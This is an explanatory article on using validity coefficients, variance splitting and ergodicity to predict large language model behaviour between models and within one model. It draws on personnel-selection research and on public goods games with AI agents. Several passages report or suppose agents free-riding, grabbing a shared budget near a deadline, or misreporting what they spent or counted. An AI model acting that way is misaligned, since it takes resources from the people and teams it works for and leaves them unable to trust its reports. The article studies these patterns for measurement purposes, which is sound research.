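# Predicting AI behaviour between models and within one model: what a validity coefficient can and cannot say

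## What a validity coefficient measures, and the two predictions wanted for AI

Predictive validity is how well test scores predict later behaviour. The concept belongs to educational and occupational psychology, where schools and employers want to know whether an hour-long exam predicts performance months later. Researchers express it as a validity coefficient, the correlation between scores on the test (the predictor) and scores on the later behaviour (the criterion). The coefficient is 0 when the two have no linear relation and 1 when they have a perfect positive linear relation.

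Researchers now ask the same question about large language models, the systems behind chatbots and AI agents. A short test that predicted whether a model will cooperate or share in use would save much trial and error. The method carries over only in part, because people who use AI systems want two different predictions, and the coefficient used in personnel research applies to only one of them.

### A validity study in personnel selection

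A firm that wants to validate a test gives it to everyone who applies for a job and puts the scores in a drawer. It then hires some of the applicants by its usual methods. After six months or a year, supervisors who have not seen the scores rate each new employee's performance. Every employee $i$ now has two numbers, a test score $x_i$ and a performance rating $y_i$, and the researcher computes

$$r = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i-\bar{x})(y_i-\bar{y})}{(n-1)\,s_x s_y}$$

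where $\bar{x}$ and $\bar{y}$ are the averages and $s_x$ and $s_y$ the standard deviations. The top of the fraction grows when people who score above average also perform above average, and the bottom rescales the result to run from −1 to 1. The coefficient is also a slope: someone who scores one standard deviation above the mean should, on average, perform $r$ standard deviations above the mean.

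The index $i$ sets the unit of analysis, meaning what one data point stands for. Here each data point stands for a person, so the coefficient describes differences among people. Each employee gets a single rating, which hides the differences between their good and bad weeks.

Current validity figures for human workers come largely from Sackett, Zhang and colleagues. *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection*, their 2022 re-analysis, pooled earlier meta-analyses and estimated a mean validity of .42 for structured interviews, in which every applicant answers the same questions, and .31 for tests of general cognitive ability. An influential 1998 summary had put both at .51, largely because earlier analysts had overcorrected for range restriction, the narrower spread of scores among people a firm has already selected.

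Even the lower figures are adjusted estimates. The raw correlation for cognitive ability was .236. Supervisors' ratings are noisy, with an estimated reliability of .60, so Sackett and colleagues divided the raw correlation by the square root of .60 to estimate the test's correlation with performance measured without error. The result is about .31. *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability* (2023) gives .22, adjusted from a raw value of .16, in a meta-analysis of 153 21st-century samples totalling 40,740 people. The debate continues, and Kulikowski, Cucina and colleagues argue in *In defence of cognitive ability testing* (2025) that the evidence supports continued use of such tests.

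An average of this kind also hides wide variation. In a follow-up, *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*, Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023) reported that the middle 80 per cent of validities for structured interviews runs from .18 to .66, depending on the job, the quality of the interview and how a study measures performance. They also noted that about 80 per cent of the studies behind such averages are concurrent, meaning that researchers tested people already in the job and compared the results with their performance at the time. Much of the evidence on "prediction" in this literature therefore involves no forecast, which matters when someone holds AI research to the human standard.

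### What a coefficient of .3 buys

Whether a validity coefficient of .30 is large depends on how the employer uses it. By a measure common in the 1930s, it is nearly worthless, because it reduces the typical error in forecasting one person's performance by only about 5 per cent. The formula for this reduction is $1-\sqrt{1-r^2}$, where $r$ is the validity coefficient.

Taylor and Russell (1939), in *The Relationship of Validity Coefficients to the Practical Effectiveness of Tests*, thought this was the wrong measure for hiring. An employer wants to know what share of the people it hires will be satisfactory, and their tables give that share. Suppose half of the present workforce is satisfactory and the test has a validity of .30. If the firm hires the top-scoring tenth of applicants, it can expect 71 per cent of them to be satisfactory. The figure falls to 67 per cent if it hires the top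 fifth, 60 per cent if it hires the top half, and 52 per cent if it hires nine in ten, which is hardly better than the 50 per cent expected without the test.

The share of employees who are satisfactory also matters. If only one in ten is, selecting the top tenth with the same coefficient means that 22 per cent of new hires are satisfactory. That is more than double the base rate, but most of the new hires are still unsatisfactory.

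Investing in People's *The Naylor-Shine Table for Determining the Increase in Mean Criterion Score* measures the gain as a rise in average performance, which requires no cutoff between success and failure. With a validity of .30 and the top tenth of applicants hired, the average hire performs about half a standard deviation better than the average applicant would.

All these figures assume that test scores and performance jointly follow a normal distribution. *Taylor-Russell and the Thomas-Owen-Gunst multivariate extension*, a guide to software for such calculations, advises readers to treat this as a modelling assumption. The guide also cautions that the 71 per cent is an expected proportion, and that the actual proportion in a small group can differ from it. An employer who hires a hundred people will get about 71 good ones, but an employer who hires one person has only a 71 per cent chance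 of a good one. A modest coefficient is useful when there are many applicants and many places to fill, and an organisation choosing an AI model usually has neither.

### Models, versions, contexts and runs

When these ideas are applied to AI, a *model* takes the place of a person. A model is a trained system, such as GPT-4o or Llama 3.3 70B, whose parameters its developer has fixed. Developers often release several *versions* under one product name. Because a change of parameters can change behaviour, it is safest to count each version as a separate model, but researchers can't always tell which version they are using. Alexander and Kling (2026), in *Validity Without Ground Truth*, could access the two newest of their six models only under undated names, so some comparisons between sessions a week apart may have involved different versions.

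A *context* is a situation in which a model acts, made up of the prompt, the task, the tools, the partners and the stakes. A *run* is one execution of a model in one context, with no memory of earlier runs. Runs in the same context can differ because language models usually pick each piece of text at random, with some pieces more likely than others.

Alexander and Kling's experiment has all of these parts. They asked six models to advise a household on how to vote on a tax for cleaner water. Nine policies, ten tax levels and three household incomes make 270 contexts, and ten runs per context for each model make 16,200 votes. At an income of $75,000, Claude Haiku 4.5 voted yes in all 600 runs of the first round, whatever the tax, even when the household would pay $3,000 a year. Claude Sonnet 5's share of yes votes fell as the tax rose and reached zero at $3,000. An average over all tax levels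 would hide this effect of the tax, which is the most useful fact about Sonnet 5's advice.

Personnel research has no real counterpart to the run. An applicant who takes a test twice remembers the first attempt, and an employee can't repeat the same workday under identical conditions. A researcher can put a model through the same situation many times, and can reduce random error by adding runs. When the true share is near one half, the standard error of a vote share is about .15 with ten runs and about .05 with a hundred.

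### Choosing a model and forecasting a model

A firm that wants several AI agents to share one cloud-computing budget must first decide which model to deploy. It must then decide which tasks to hand over and how closely to monitor the work. For the second decision, it needs to know what the chosen model will do in a given context, such as near a deadline or when working with a partner that overspends.

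Choosing among models resembles hiring, and the choice depends on how the candidates differ. If every model shares fairly in quiet periods and grabs resources near a deadline, all to the same degree, then context strongly affects the budget but gives the firm no reason to prefer one model over another. A test helps the firm choose only if the models differ in their later conduct and the test scores track those differences.

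The forecast concerns only one model, so differences among models no longer matter. Suppose the chosen model scored 14 on a test of cooperation. That score is the same before a deadline as after it, so the standard deviation $s_x$ across contexts in the formula above is zero, and the coefficient is undefined. A single score can at best forecast the model's general level of conduct. To forecast where the model will behave better or worse than its own average, the firm needs a predictor that varies from context to context.

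Most existing work has the structure of the hiring problem. Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, gave 17 models questionnaires on sexism, racism and morality that psychologists had designed for people. They then gave the models practical tasks, such as writing reference letters for men and women. For each model they averaged five runs of the questionnaire and five of the task, then ranked the models on both and correlated the ranks. One model followed the task instructions too poorly to be included, which left 16 data points. The correlations were weakly positive or negative, and for sexism and racism they were negative throughout. A buyer who picked the model with the least sexist answers would have tended to get one that wrote more stereotyped letters. These correlations can't show which requests draw the worst letters from a particular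 model, because the averaging removed that information.

Jung and colleagues also ask whether a language model counts as an individual or a population, but leave the question open. Some researchers treat it as a population and create "individuals" by telling the model to adopt different personas. For the two decisions at issue, the answer depends on the purpose. A buyer compares models, so each model is an individual and the models on offer are the population. Someone supervising a single model needs a population of contexts.

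A firm buying AI also has few models to choose from. If two models differ in test score and the validity across models is .30, the higher scorer is the better one at work about 60 per cent of the time, again assuming normality. Choosing the top scorer of three gains a quarter of a standard deviation in work performance on average, half of what an employer gains by hiring the top tenth of a long list of applicants. The firm may then run thousands of copies of that one model, so a bad choice is not offset by good ones.

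### Cooperation in a game and cooperation at work

Cooperation makes a convenient example of both problems, because economists have a standard laboratory test for it. In a public goods game, each of $N$ players receives an endowment $e$ and decides how much of it, $c_i$, to put into a common pool. The experimenter multiplies the pool by a factor $\alpha$, greater than 1 and smaller than $N$, and divides it equally among all players, whatever each put in. Player $i$ ends up with

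$$\pi_i = (e - c_i) + \frac{\alpha \sum_{j=1}^{N} c_j}{N}$$

*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gave 7 agents 20 tokens each and multiplied contributions to the pool by 1.6. Each token contributed therefore earns the group 1.6 tokens but returns only about 0.23 to the agent that gave it. Each agent ends with 32 tokens if everyone gives everything, and with 20 if nobody gives. An agent that keeps everything while the other six give everything ends with about 47. Economists call this temptation the free-rider problem.

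In their full version, which lets agents join a group that can punish and reward its members, average contributions differed widely among models from 2024 and early 2025. Llama 3.3 70B contributed 18.7 tokens, GPT-4o 13.7 and o1-mini 5.4. A buyer comparing models wants a test that shows differences this large. But the o1-mini average is a poor guide to any single decision, because its agents were high contributors, with 15 tokens or more, in 24 per cent of cases and free riders, with 5 or fewer, in 69 per cent. Anyone deploying such a model will want to know what distinguishes the generous cases from the rest, which the average doesn't show.

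The criterion is how agents behave when they work from a shared budget. Several agents draw on one allowance of computing time or credits, and a researcher records, for instance, what fraction of its spending each agent puts into steps the whole team needs, such as cleaning a shared dataset. In *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows*, Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens (2026) compared 41 models and used such a game as one of six predictors of the quality of scientific reports that teams of agents write under a common budget.

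Research on people gives some reason to doubt that a game will predict work very well. Sackett and colleagues found that tests which sample the job, such as work samples and tests of job knowledge, tend to predict performance better than measures of general traits. A public goods game reproduces the incentives of shared-budget work but almost none of its content, so it falls somewhere between these two kinds of test. Only testing can show whether the human pattern holds for language models.

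The same game and the same work can serve either decision, but the data points differ.

| | Choosing among models | Forecasting one model |
|---|---|---|
| One data point | One model | One context |
| Predictor | The model's mean contribution in the game, over many runs | The model's mean contribution in a version of the game that matches the context in partners, stakes and framing, over many runs |
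| Criterion | The model's mean conduct in shared-budget work, over many contexts | The model's mean conduct at work in that context, over many runs |
| Sample size | Number of models | Number of contexts |

Suppose a laboratory observes 5 models in 40 work contexts and runs each model 20 times in each context. It has 4,000 records, but only 5 data points for choosing among models and 40 for forecasting the behaviour of any one model. More runs would make these data points more precise but would not add new ones. A study of one model, however many contexts it covered, would give a buyer only one data point for choosing among models.

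## How the same data give different correlations between models and within them

A laboratory that observes 5 models in 40 work contexts can also compute a single pooled correlation from all 200 pairs of game and work scores, ignoring which model produced each pair. This gives it a larger sample, but the pooled correlation mixes differences between models with changes within each model, in proportions that depend on which models and contexts the laboratory studied.

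### Splitting a pooled correlation

Let $x_{mc}$ be the score of model $m$ in the version of the public goods game that matches context $c$, and let $y_{mc}$ be how cooperatively the same model behaves at work in that context. The distance of any game score from the overall average $\bar{x}$ is a sum:

$$x_{mc}-\bar{x} = (\bar{x}_m-\bar{x}) + (x_{mc}-\bar{x}_m)$$

Here $\bar{x}_m$ is the model's own average, $\bar{x}_m-\bar{x}$ is how far that average is from the average of all models, and $x_{mc}-\bar{x}_m$ is how far the model's score in this context is from its own average. The work scores split in the same way.

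To compute a correlation, one multiplies each game distance by the matching work distance and adds up the products. Products of a model's standing on one measure and its contextual deviation on the other cancel out, because each model's deviations sum to zero. This leaves

$$\sum (x_{mc}-\bar{x})(y_{mc}-\bar{y}) = \sum(\bar{x}_m-\bar{x})(\bar{y}_m-\bar{y}) + \sum(x_{mc}-\bar{x}_m)(y_{mc}-\bar{y}_m)$$

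The variance of each measure splits likewise. Let $\eta_x^2$ be the share of the variance in game scores that lies between models, and $\eta_y^2$ the same share for work scores. Dividing both sides by the total spread of $x$ and $y$ gives

$$r_{total} = \eta_x\,\eta_y\,r_{between} + \sqrt{(1-\eta_x^2)(1-\eta_y^2)}\;r_{within}$$

where $r_{between}$ is the correlation among the models' averages and $r_{within}$ is the correlation among the deviations from those averages. If some models have more observations than others, they count for more.

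The weights on the two correlations add up to 1 if the share of variance that lies between models is the same for both measures, and to less than 1 otherwise. Suppose that share is 90 per cent for game scores and 10 per cent for work scores. Both weights are then .30, so the pooled correlation cannot exceed .60, even if game scores predict work scores perfectly both between models and within each model.

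### Three models in three contexts

The smallest example that shows the problem has three models and three contexts. Each cell gives the game score, then the work score.

| | Context 1 | Context 2 | Context 3 | Model's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1, 3 | 2, 2 | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |
| Model B | 4, 6 | 5, 5 | 6, 4 | 5, 5 |
| Model C | 7, 9 | 8, 8 | 9, 7 | 8, 8 |

The averages rise together, so the correlation between models is +1. Inside each model the correlation is −1, because a context that raises the game score by a point lowers the work score by a point. The models' averages account for 54 of the total sum of squares of 60 on each measure, so $\eta_x^2$ and $\eta_y^2$ are both .90. The pooled correlation is

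$$.90 \times (+1) + .10 \times (-1) = .80$$

A buyer who chooses among these models by their game scores will always choose correctly, but the same scores will always mislead a supervisor deciding which contexts need watching, because Context 1 has the lowest game scores and the best conduct at work. A deadline could produce this pattern. A model that is short of time might finish the game quickly by contributing generously, but spend the shared budget at work on finishing its own part.

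The supervisor would see no sign of a problem in the pooled correlation of .80. It would have been .90 if game and work had been unrelated within each model, and 1.00 if they had been perfectly aligned. The relation within models can change the pooled correlation by at most .20, because so little of the variance is within models.

The choice of models can also change the pooled correlation. If we replace the three models with more similar ones, whose averages are 4, 5 and 6 on both measures, and keep the effects of the contexts the same, half the variance lies between models and the pooled correlation is zero. If the three models have identical averages, it is −1. Two laboratories could therefore report pooled correlations of .80 and −1 even though every model they studied responded to its contexts in the same way.

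### The ecological fallacy

Psychologists and sociologists encountered this problem long before language models existed. In 1939 the psychologist E. L. Thorndike invented data for twelve districts of a city, giving each resident an intelligence score and a number of rooms per person in the home. A modern recalculation in *The ecological fallacy* gives a correlation of exactly zero inside every district, .45 for all residents pooled, and .91 between the district averages. Because the correlation inside each district is zero, the pooled correlation comes entirely from differences between districts, and the formula above gives $\eta_x\eta_y$ as about .50.

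In real data, the correlation among individuals can even have the opposite sign from the correlation between groups. The sociologist W. S. Robinson showed this in *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals* (1950), using the 1930 United States census. Foreign-born people were more often illiterate than native-born people (9.9 per cent against 3.1 per cent), and the correlation among individuals was .118. Across the nine census divisions, the correlation between the percentages of foreign-born and illiterate people was −.619, so divisions with more immigrants tended to have less illiteracy. Since the pooled correlation among individuals is positive and the one between divisions is negative, the formula implies that the correlation within divisions must have been positive.

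The formula is a rearrangement of Robinson's, which he solved for the correlation between groups because sociologists of his time had figures for districts and wanted to draw conclusions about people. He concluded that they could not use correlations between districts in place of correlations between individuals. The two could be equal in theory, but he thought the necessary conditions very unlikely in practice. He also showed why correlations between groups tend to be large. The correlation between race and illiteracy was .203 among individuals, .773 across the states and .946 across the nine divisions, because averaging over larger groups removes more of the variation among individuals. Averaging several versions of a model into one "family" could inflate a correlation in AI research in the same way.

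The name "ecological fallacy" came later, from the sociologist Hanan Selvin in 1958. For AI, the group is the model and its members are the contexts in which it acts, so the closest human parallel is one person observed many times. *Individuals are not small groups, II* (Kurz, 2019) simulates the methodologist Ellen Hamaker's example of typing speed and errors. Among 50 simulated typists, those who type faster make fewer errors, with a correlation of about −.70, because skilled typists are both quick and accurate. But each typist makes more errors when hurrying, and the correlations within individuals cluster around +.30. The first correlation comes from differences in skill between people and the second from differences in haste between occasions, so they are guaranteed to agree only under a demanding condition called ergodicity.

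The correlation within a language model varies widely from one model to another. In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) asked 11 models about their attitudes and intentions towards a specific task, then gave them the task in the same conversation. The tasks measured risk-taking, flattery of the user, honesty and implicit bias. For each model and task, they collected about 54 observations by varying the sampling temperature, random seed, system prompt and questionnaire version, and correlated answers with behaviour across them. The average correlation within models was +.25, but it was +.75 for Claude 4.5 Haiku and −.53 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A single $r_{within}$ can therefore average over models with slopes of opposite sign.

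These correlations do not yet show that a questionnaire can predict how a model will behave across different kinds of work. Kocielnik and colleagues varied only small technical settings, and each model performed the task with its own questionnaire answers still in the conversation. When the researchers put the questionnaire and the task in separate conversations, the correlation collapsed for most models.

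### How far one score per model can go

When each model has only one test score, all the variance in $x$ lies between models, so $\eta_x = 1$ and the formula shrinks to

$$r_{total} = \eta_y\,r_{between}$$

Even a flawless test, with $r_{between} = 1$, cannot correlate with individual work scores more strongly than $\eta_y$, because the limit depends on the behaviour being predicted. If models differ little from one another compared with how much each one varies, no single score for a model can predict its behaviour well on a particular occasion.

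The intraclass correlation (ICC) expresses this limit for a whole population of models:

$$ICC = \frac{\sigma^2_{between}}{\sigma^2_{between}+\sigma^2_{within}}$$

The quantity $\eta_y^2$ is the share of a sample's variation in a behaviour that lies between models. In small samples it tends to overestimate the true share, because chance alone makes the models' averages differ. If three models do not differ at all and each is observed three times, $\eta_y^2$ will average about .25.

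A single episode of work is one run in one context drawn at random. If 10 per cent of the variance in such episodes lies between models, even a perfect model-level score correlates with single episodes at $\sqrt{.10} = .32$ at most. This is similar to the modest coefficients found in personnel research, although the test here has no flaws.

The picture changes if the criterion is an average. In the mean of $n$ independent episodes per model, the variance within models falls to $\sigma^2_{within}/n$ while the variance between models stays as it was. The share between models becomes

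$$ICC_n = \frac{n \times ICC}{1+(n-1)\times ICC}$$

When scores are averaged over 20 episodes, the variance between models is still .10, but the variance within them drops from .90 to .045. The share of variance that lies between models is then .10/.145, or 69 per cent, and its square root is .83.

| Episodes in the average | Share of variance between models | Highest possible correlation |
|---|---|---|
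| 1 | 10% | .32 |
| 5 | 36% | .60 |
| 20 | 69% | .83 |
| 100 | 92% | .96 |

Both .32 and .83 are correct for the same test and the same models. The first is the score's correlation with a model's behaviour on one occasion, and the second is its correlation with the model's average over 20 occasions. Assuming normal distributions, the higher-scoring of two models will behave better on a single occasion about 60 per cent of the time and have the better 20-occasion average about 81 per cent of the time. The correlation with the average is more relevant to a firm that runs an agent on thousands of small tasks, while a firm that lets an agent make a single large purchase needs the single-occasion figure.

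Averaging has removed from the criterion the variation that a supervisor wants to forecast, without making any episode easier to predict. Whether that variation can be forecast depends on its source. Suppose the 90 per cent of variance within models consists of 30 points from systematic responses to context and 60 points from chance differences between runs. A perfect predictor of one model's responses to context would then correlate at .58 with single runs and at .95 with the mean of 20 runs in each context.

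### Averaging over runs and averaging over contexts

The table assumes that the 20 episodes come from different contexts. If a researcher observes every model 20 times in the same context, only the chance differences between runs average out. With the figures above, if each model responds to contexts in its own way, averaging does not reduce the 30 points of context variance, and the highest possible correlation between the average and the models' general level is .48 instead of .83. Twenty observations of a model before one deadline give a good estimate of how it behaves before that deadline, but a poor estimate of how it behaves in general.

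*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) applies this logic to several evaluations and works out which additional observations are worth their cost. In one, a safety benchmark, three AI judges decide whether models' responses are safe. Differences among the judges account for 43.8 per cent of the variance in the average score, and disagreement about particular items accounts for another 16.7 per cent. Adding items would not reduce the differences among judges. Using three judges and three wordings of the prompt, instead of one of each, cuts the standard error by 49 per cent at nine times the cost. Adding two more wordings and repeating everything eight times cuts it by only another 5 per cent, at 120 times the original cost.

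The best use of money depends on the test. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam scored with an answer key, differences among questions make up about 80 per cent of the variance, and Messing's method puts money into more questions first. A study of shared-budget work would probably need many contexts, as well as several judges if AI rates how cooperative the agents are. In both of Messing's examples, repeating an identical call more times was a poor use of money.

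Averaging can also make a published ICC misleading. *DERELAB* (2026), a test of reasoning in which new information can overturn an earlier conclusion, reports an ICC of .949 for eight models in two versions of the task. Each score used to calculate it is the accuracy over a batch of 30 conversations. If the conversations are independent, solving the formula for $ICC_n$ for the single-conversation ICC gives about .38. The calculation also treats the two versions of the task as separate units, so some of the "between" variance comes from differences between tasks.

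*When Is Noise Response Universal?* (2026) warns against a related mistake. The paper examines how much models' outputs shift when researchers add random noise to the input, and how much of that shift depends on the model. If researchers estimated the variation within a model from repeated averages over a whole dataset, adding more sentences would make those averages steadier and push the ICC towards 1. The paper therefore measures variation within a model on one input at a time, so that the size of the dataset doesn't affect it.

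### What studies have measured

The 10 per cent in the example is an assumption. Several studies have divided the variation in language models' behaviour into variation between models and variation within them, but they define these two categories differently.

Kriegmair and Wulff (2026), in *Machine individuality*, asked 10 open-weight models to rate more than 100,000 words on 14 scales, such as how pleasant, how concrete or how masculine a word is. They collected five ratings of each word from each model, 74.9 million in all, and split every rating into components:

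$$y_{wmk} = \mu + \tau_w + \beta_m + \iota_{wm} + \varepsilon_{wmk}$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall mean, $\tau_w$ is the effect of word $w$ shared by all models, $\beta_m$ is the tendency of model $m$ to rate everything high or low, $\iota_{wm}$ is the deviation specific to model $m$ on word $w$, and $\varepsilon_{wmk}$ is the variation between repeats.

Boustanifar and Mansouri (2026), in *Same Text, Different Numbers*, gave models from seven providers the transcripts of 1,946 conference calls in which company managers answered analysts' questions. The models scored each call on 13 measures, including sentiment, integrity and climate risk. Each model scored each call once, with random sampling turned off.

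In a third study, *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling*, Shao, Tao and colleagues (2026) had nine models complete seven psychological questionnaires in Chinese and English, five times in each language. They turned each completed set into a profile of 20 scores and measured the distances between profiles.

| | Between models | Within a model | Result |
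|---|---|---|---|
| Kriegmair and Wulff | General tendency to rate words high or low | Changes from word to word and from repeat to repeat | Shared word differences 32.1%; model-specific word differences 16.9% on average (4.8–34.0%) |
| Boustanifar and Mansouri | General tendency to score calls high or low | Changes from call to call | Between providers 33.4%; shared call differences 34.4%; provider-specific call differences and noise 32.2% |
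| Shao and colleagues | Distance between profiles of different models | Distance between repeated profiles of one model | Within-model distances substantially smaller |

The 16.9 per cent in *Machine individuality* is the share of variance that comes from models differing on particular words, not an ICC. These differences are positive for some words and negative for others, so they nearly cancel in an average over thousands of words. A single score per model would keep only the general tendency $\beta_m$. Someone predicting one model from word to word can use what all models share, which can be learned from any of them, and what is peculiar to this model, which requires observing the model itself. Together these make up 49 per cent of the variance.

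The peculiarities are more than noise. Kriegmair and Wulff used departures from the consensus on 13 scales to predict each model's departures on the remaining one. On average, a model's own departures predicted 1.7 to 3.4 times as much of the variance as other models' departures did. They leave open whether these peculiarities carry over to later behaviour.

The 33.4 per cent of variance that Boustanifar and Mansouri found between providers is much closer to an ICC as defined here. A perfect score for each model's general tendency would correlate with single scores at about $\sqrt{.334} = .58$. If all the models score the same call, differences among calls drop out and the limit rises to about .71. These figures are rough because the shares are averages over very different measures. For sentiment, differences among calls that are shared across all providers' scores account for 74 per cent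 of the variance, leaving at most 26 per cent for differences between providers. For integrity, the shared differences among calls account for 13 per cent.

A large difference between models may also have nothing to do with disposition. Agreement was lowest on a measure that should have been mechanical, the share of words in a call that are specific, such as names, dates and sums of money. Only 4 per cent of the variance in this measure lay between calls. The models reported or implied total word counts from about a tenth of the true number to more than double it. When the researchers used the true word count instead, the average rank correlation between providers rose from .23 to .47. A study of shared budgets could go wrong in the same way if it relied on agents to report what they had spent.

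Boustanifar and Mansouri wanted to measure calls, not models, so they averaged over models. They calculated how reliable the average of seven providers is for ranking calls ($G$) and for fixing the level of a score ($\Phi$):

$$G = \frac{\sigma^2_{call}}{\sigma^2_{call}+\sigma^2_{residual}/7} \qquad \Phi = \frac{\sigma^2_{call}}{\sigma^2_{call}+\sigma^2_{provider}/7+\sigma^2_{residual}/7}$$

A provider that scores every call too high raises the level of the scores without changing the ranking. $G$, which excludes such shifts from error, averaged .84 over the 13 measures, while $\Phi$, which includes them, averaged .72. Similarly, a buyer who only ranks models can test them all in the same unusually easy contexts with little harm. But if the buyer requires an agent to devote at least a third of its spending to shared needs, easy contexts will make every model look better than it is.

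Shao and colleagues use "within" in its narrowest sense. They measure distances within a model by repeating identical questionnaires, so these distances mostly reflect chance differences between runs, and it is not surprising that models look distinct by this standard. A classifier trained on four of the five rounds named the right model for about 84 per cent of the profiles from the remaining round, compared with 11 per cent for guessing. When classifiers were trained in one language and tested in the other, the best results were 78 and 73 per cent, so even a mild change of context made the models harder to tell apart. The researchers caution that it still has to be shown when such profiles predict behaviour beyond the questionnaires.

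The share of variance that lies between models (the ICC) can differ greatly from one outcome to another, even when the models are the same. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) reports ICCs of .044 for ratings of how related items are, .361 for a type of hallucination and .491 for recognition accuracy, all from one experiment with six models. The paper calls these figures indicative, because six models are too few for a precise estimate. The figures are also not strictly comparable. For hallucination and recognition, the variance within models is 3.29, the constant that logistic regression assumes for yes-or-no outcomes, so those two ICCs are shares of variance on a log-odds scale, not of the variance in single answers.

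Low variation between whole reruns can also hide chance variation in single answers. *ReasonBENCH* (2025), a study of how stable models' results on reasoning tasks are, found that repeat effects account for only 0.6 per cent of the variance when the comparison is between models. Repeat effects measure how much better or worse one whole rerun comes out than another. A further 26.7 per cent of the variance remains unexplained after accounting for tasks, models, their combinations and output length, and this remainder would include any chance differences in single answers.

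None of these studies measures cooperation in deployment, and word ratings or questionnaire answers are a weak guide to it. The public goods game allows a rough estimate of how much of the variance in cooperation lies between models. In the experiment by Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, the average contributions of Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-4o and o1-mini have a variance of about 30. Contributions must be between 0 and 20 tokens, so a model with an average of $\mu$ can have a variance of at most $\mu(20-\mu)$, which occurs when every contribution is either 0 or 20. This maximum averages about 63 for the three models, so at least 30/(30 + 63), or 32 per cent, of the total variance lies between them. The figure was bound to be high because the models' averages differ so much, and all their decisions came from a single game. The share could be far smaller in shared-budget work, with more similar models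 and more varied contexts.

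## When a finding about a population holds for one individual

Splitting a pooled correlation shows that the correlation between models can differ from the correlation within them, but it doesn't show when a researcher may use one in place of the other. The psychologist Peter Molenaar addressed that question for people in *A Manifesto on Psychology as Idiographic Science* (2004), using the concept of ergodicity from physics. If the process that produces the data is ergodic, statistics across individuals match statistics across occasions within one individual. Molenaar argued that psychological processes are almost never ergodic.

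### Molenaar's two conditions

Imagine a table of scores with a row for each person and a column for each occasion, where $x_{it}$ is the score of person $i$ on occasion $t$. Most psychological studies observe one column, meaning many people once. A study of a single person observes one row. With $N$ people and $T$ occasions, the averages of a column and of a row are

$$\bar{x}_{\cdot t}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}x_{it} \qquad\qquad \bar{x}_{i\cdot}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}x_{it}$$

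If the process is ergodic, the averages of every row and every column approach the same value as the table grows. The same is true of variances and of correlations between variables. A researcher could then observe either a row or a column, whichever is easier. Borsboom and Haslbeck (2024), in *Integrating Intra- and Interindividual Phenomena in Psychological Theories*, compare this with a gas, whose particles are interchangeable except for their position and momentum.

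A finding about a population holds for one individual only if the process behind it meets two conditions. Homogeneity means that every individual follows the same process, and stationarity means that the process does not change over time. Hamaker and Schuurman (2025), in *Ergodicity in psychology*, illustrate both with examples from school. Some children who feel in control of their schoolwork try harder, while others relax. A study that pooled the two groups might find no link between control and effort, even though every child has one. Stationarity fails when students learn calculus, because they are probably more frustrated at the start than later. A survey of the class in its first week would misrepresent the rest of the course even if all the students learned the same way.

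Homogeneity requires individuals to have the same average levels as well as the same relations between variables. In another of Hamaker and Schuurman's examples, everyone's anxiety falls by the same amount after a drink, but people who drink more are also more anxious in general. A survey on a single evening would link drinking with more anxiety, even though a drink reduces each person's anxiety. Language models also fail this condition. Llama 3.3 70B and o1-mini contributed such different amounts in the public goods game that no statistic that depends on the average level can be right for both.

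In *The new person-specific paradigm in psychology*, Molenaar and Campbell concluded that analyses of differences between people can be applied to an individual only in rare cases. In all other cases, they wanted psychologists to analyse variation within the individual.

### How psychology came to study populations

In 1894 the philosopher Wilhelm Windelband called disciplines that describe particular cases, such as history, "idiographic", and those that seek general laws "nomothetic". Gordon Allport brought the two words into American personality psychology in 1937. By then psychology had two research traditions. Borsboom and Haslbeck trace one to Wundt, Helmholtz and Fechner, who wanted to know how the individual mind works, and the other to Galton, Cattell and Spearman, who wanted to know how people differ. According to *Rating scales institutionalise a network of logical errors and conceptual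 problems*, William Stern considered variation within people as important as variation between them, and founded a sub-discipline for each.

The study of differences between people came to dominate psychology, partly because there was a market for it. *Psychology's Questionable Research Fundamentals (QRFs)* links the change to group experiments, rating scales, new statistics and the growth of the testing industry, including its work for the American army in the First World War. Psychologists began to report averages and correlations over many people but still interpreted them as facts about a person.

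Idiographic prediction means predicting what one individual will do from repeated observations of that individual. It does not rule out general laws, because, as Hamaker and Schuurman point out, a researcher can study many individuals one at a time and check whether the same pattern appears in each. A researcher could likewise study ten models separately and claim a general rule about deadlines only if it held in all ten. Phan, Modersitzki and colleagues argue that the distinction between nomothetic research, which seeks general laws, and idiographic research is too coarse to classify studies, because people confuse it with other distinctions.

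### Six datasets on people

Molenaar's argument is mathematical and does not show how far real data depart from ergodicity. Fisher, Medaglia and Jeronimus (2018), in *Lack of group-to-individual generalizability is a threat to human subjects research*, measured this in six existing datasets. In five, people had rated their moods one to ten times a day for six to a hundred days. The sixth contained heart measurements from a sleep laboratory.

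The researchers used the same observations to correlate two variables over each person's occasions and across people on each occasion. In the first dataset, this gave 78 correlations within people and 78 across people. The table shows the average correlation of each kind, with the standard deviation in brackets.

| Sample | Variables | Within a person | Across people at one moment |
|---|---|---|---|
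| People with depression or anxiety, and healthy people | Low mood and loss of pleasure | .47 (.23) | .75 (.07) |
| Same | Low mood and worry | .40 (.22) | .71 (.08) |
| Same | Fear and avoidance | .23 (.23) | .46 (.11) |
| People with trauma or panic disorders, and healthy people | Heart rate and its variation with breathing | −.35 (.22) | −.39 (.08) |
| People with personality disorders | Positive and negative feelings | .05 (.23) | .01 (.09) |
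| People with depression | Positive and negative feelings | −.33 (.28) | −.26 (.07) |
| Participants in a mindfulness trial | Positive and negative feelings | −.58 (.21) | −.50 (.09) |
| Dutch volunteers | Positive and negative feelings, low arousal | −.46 (.21) | −.66 (.07) |
| Dutch volunteers | Positive and negative feelings, high arousal | −.39 (.22) | −.43 (.08) |

Fisher and colleagues found that the two averages agreed in four of the nine comparisons, all between positive and negative feelings. The averages for heart rate also appeared to agree until the researchers removed the influence of each measurement on the next, which shrank the average within people to −.18.

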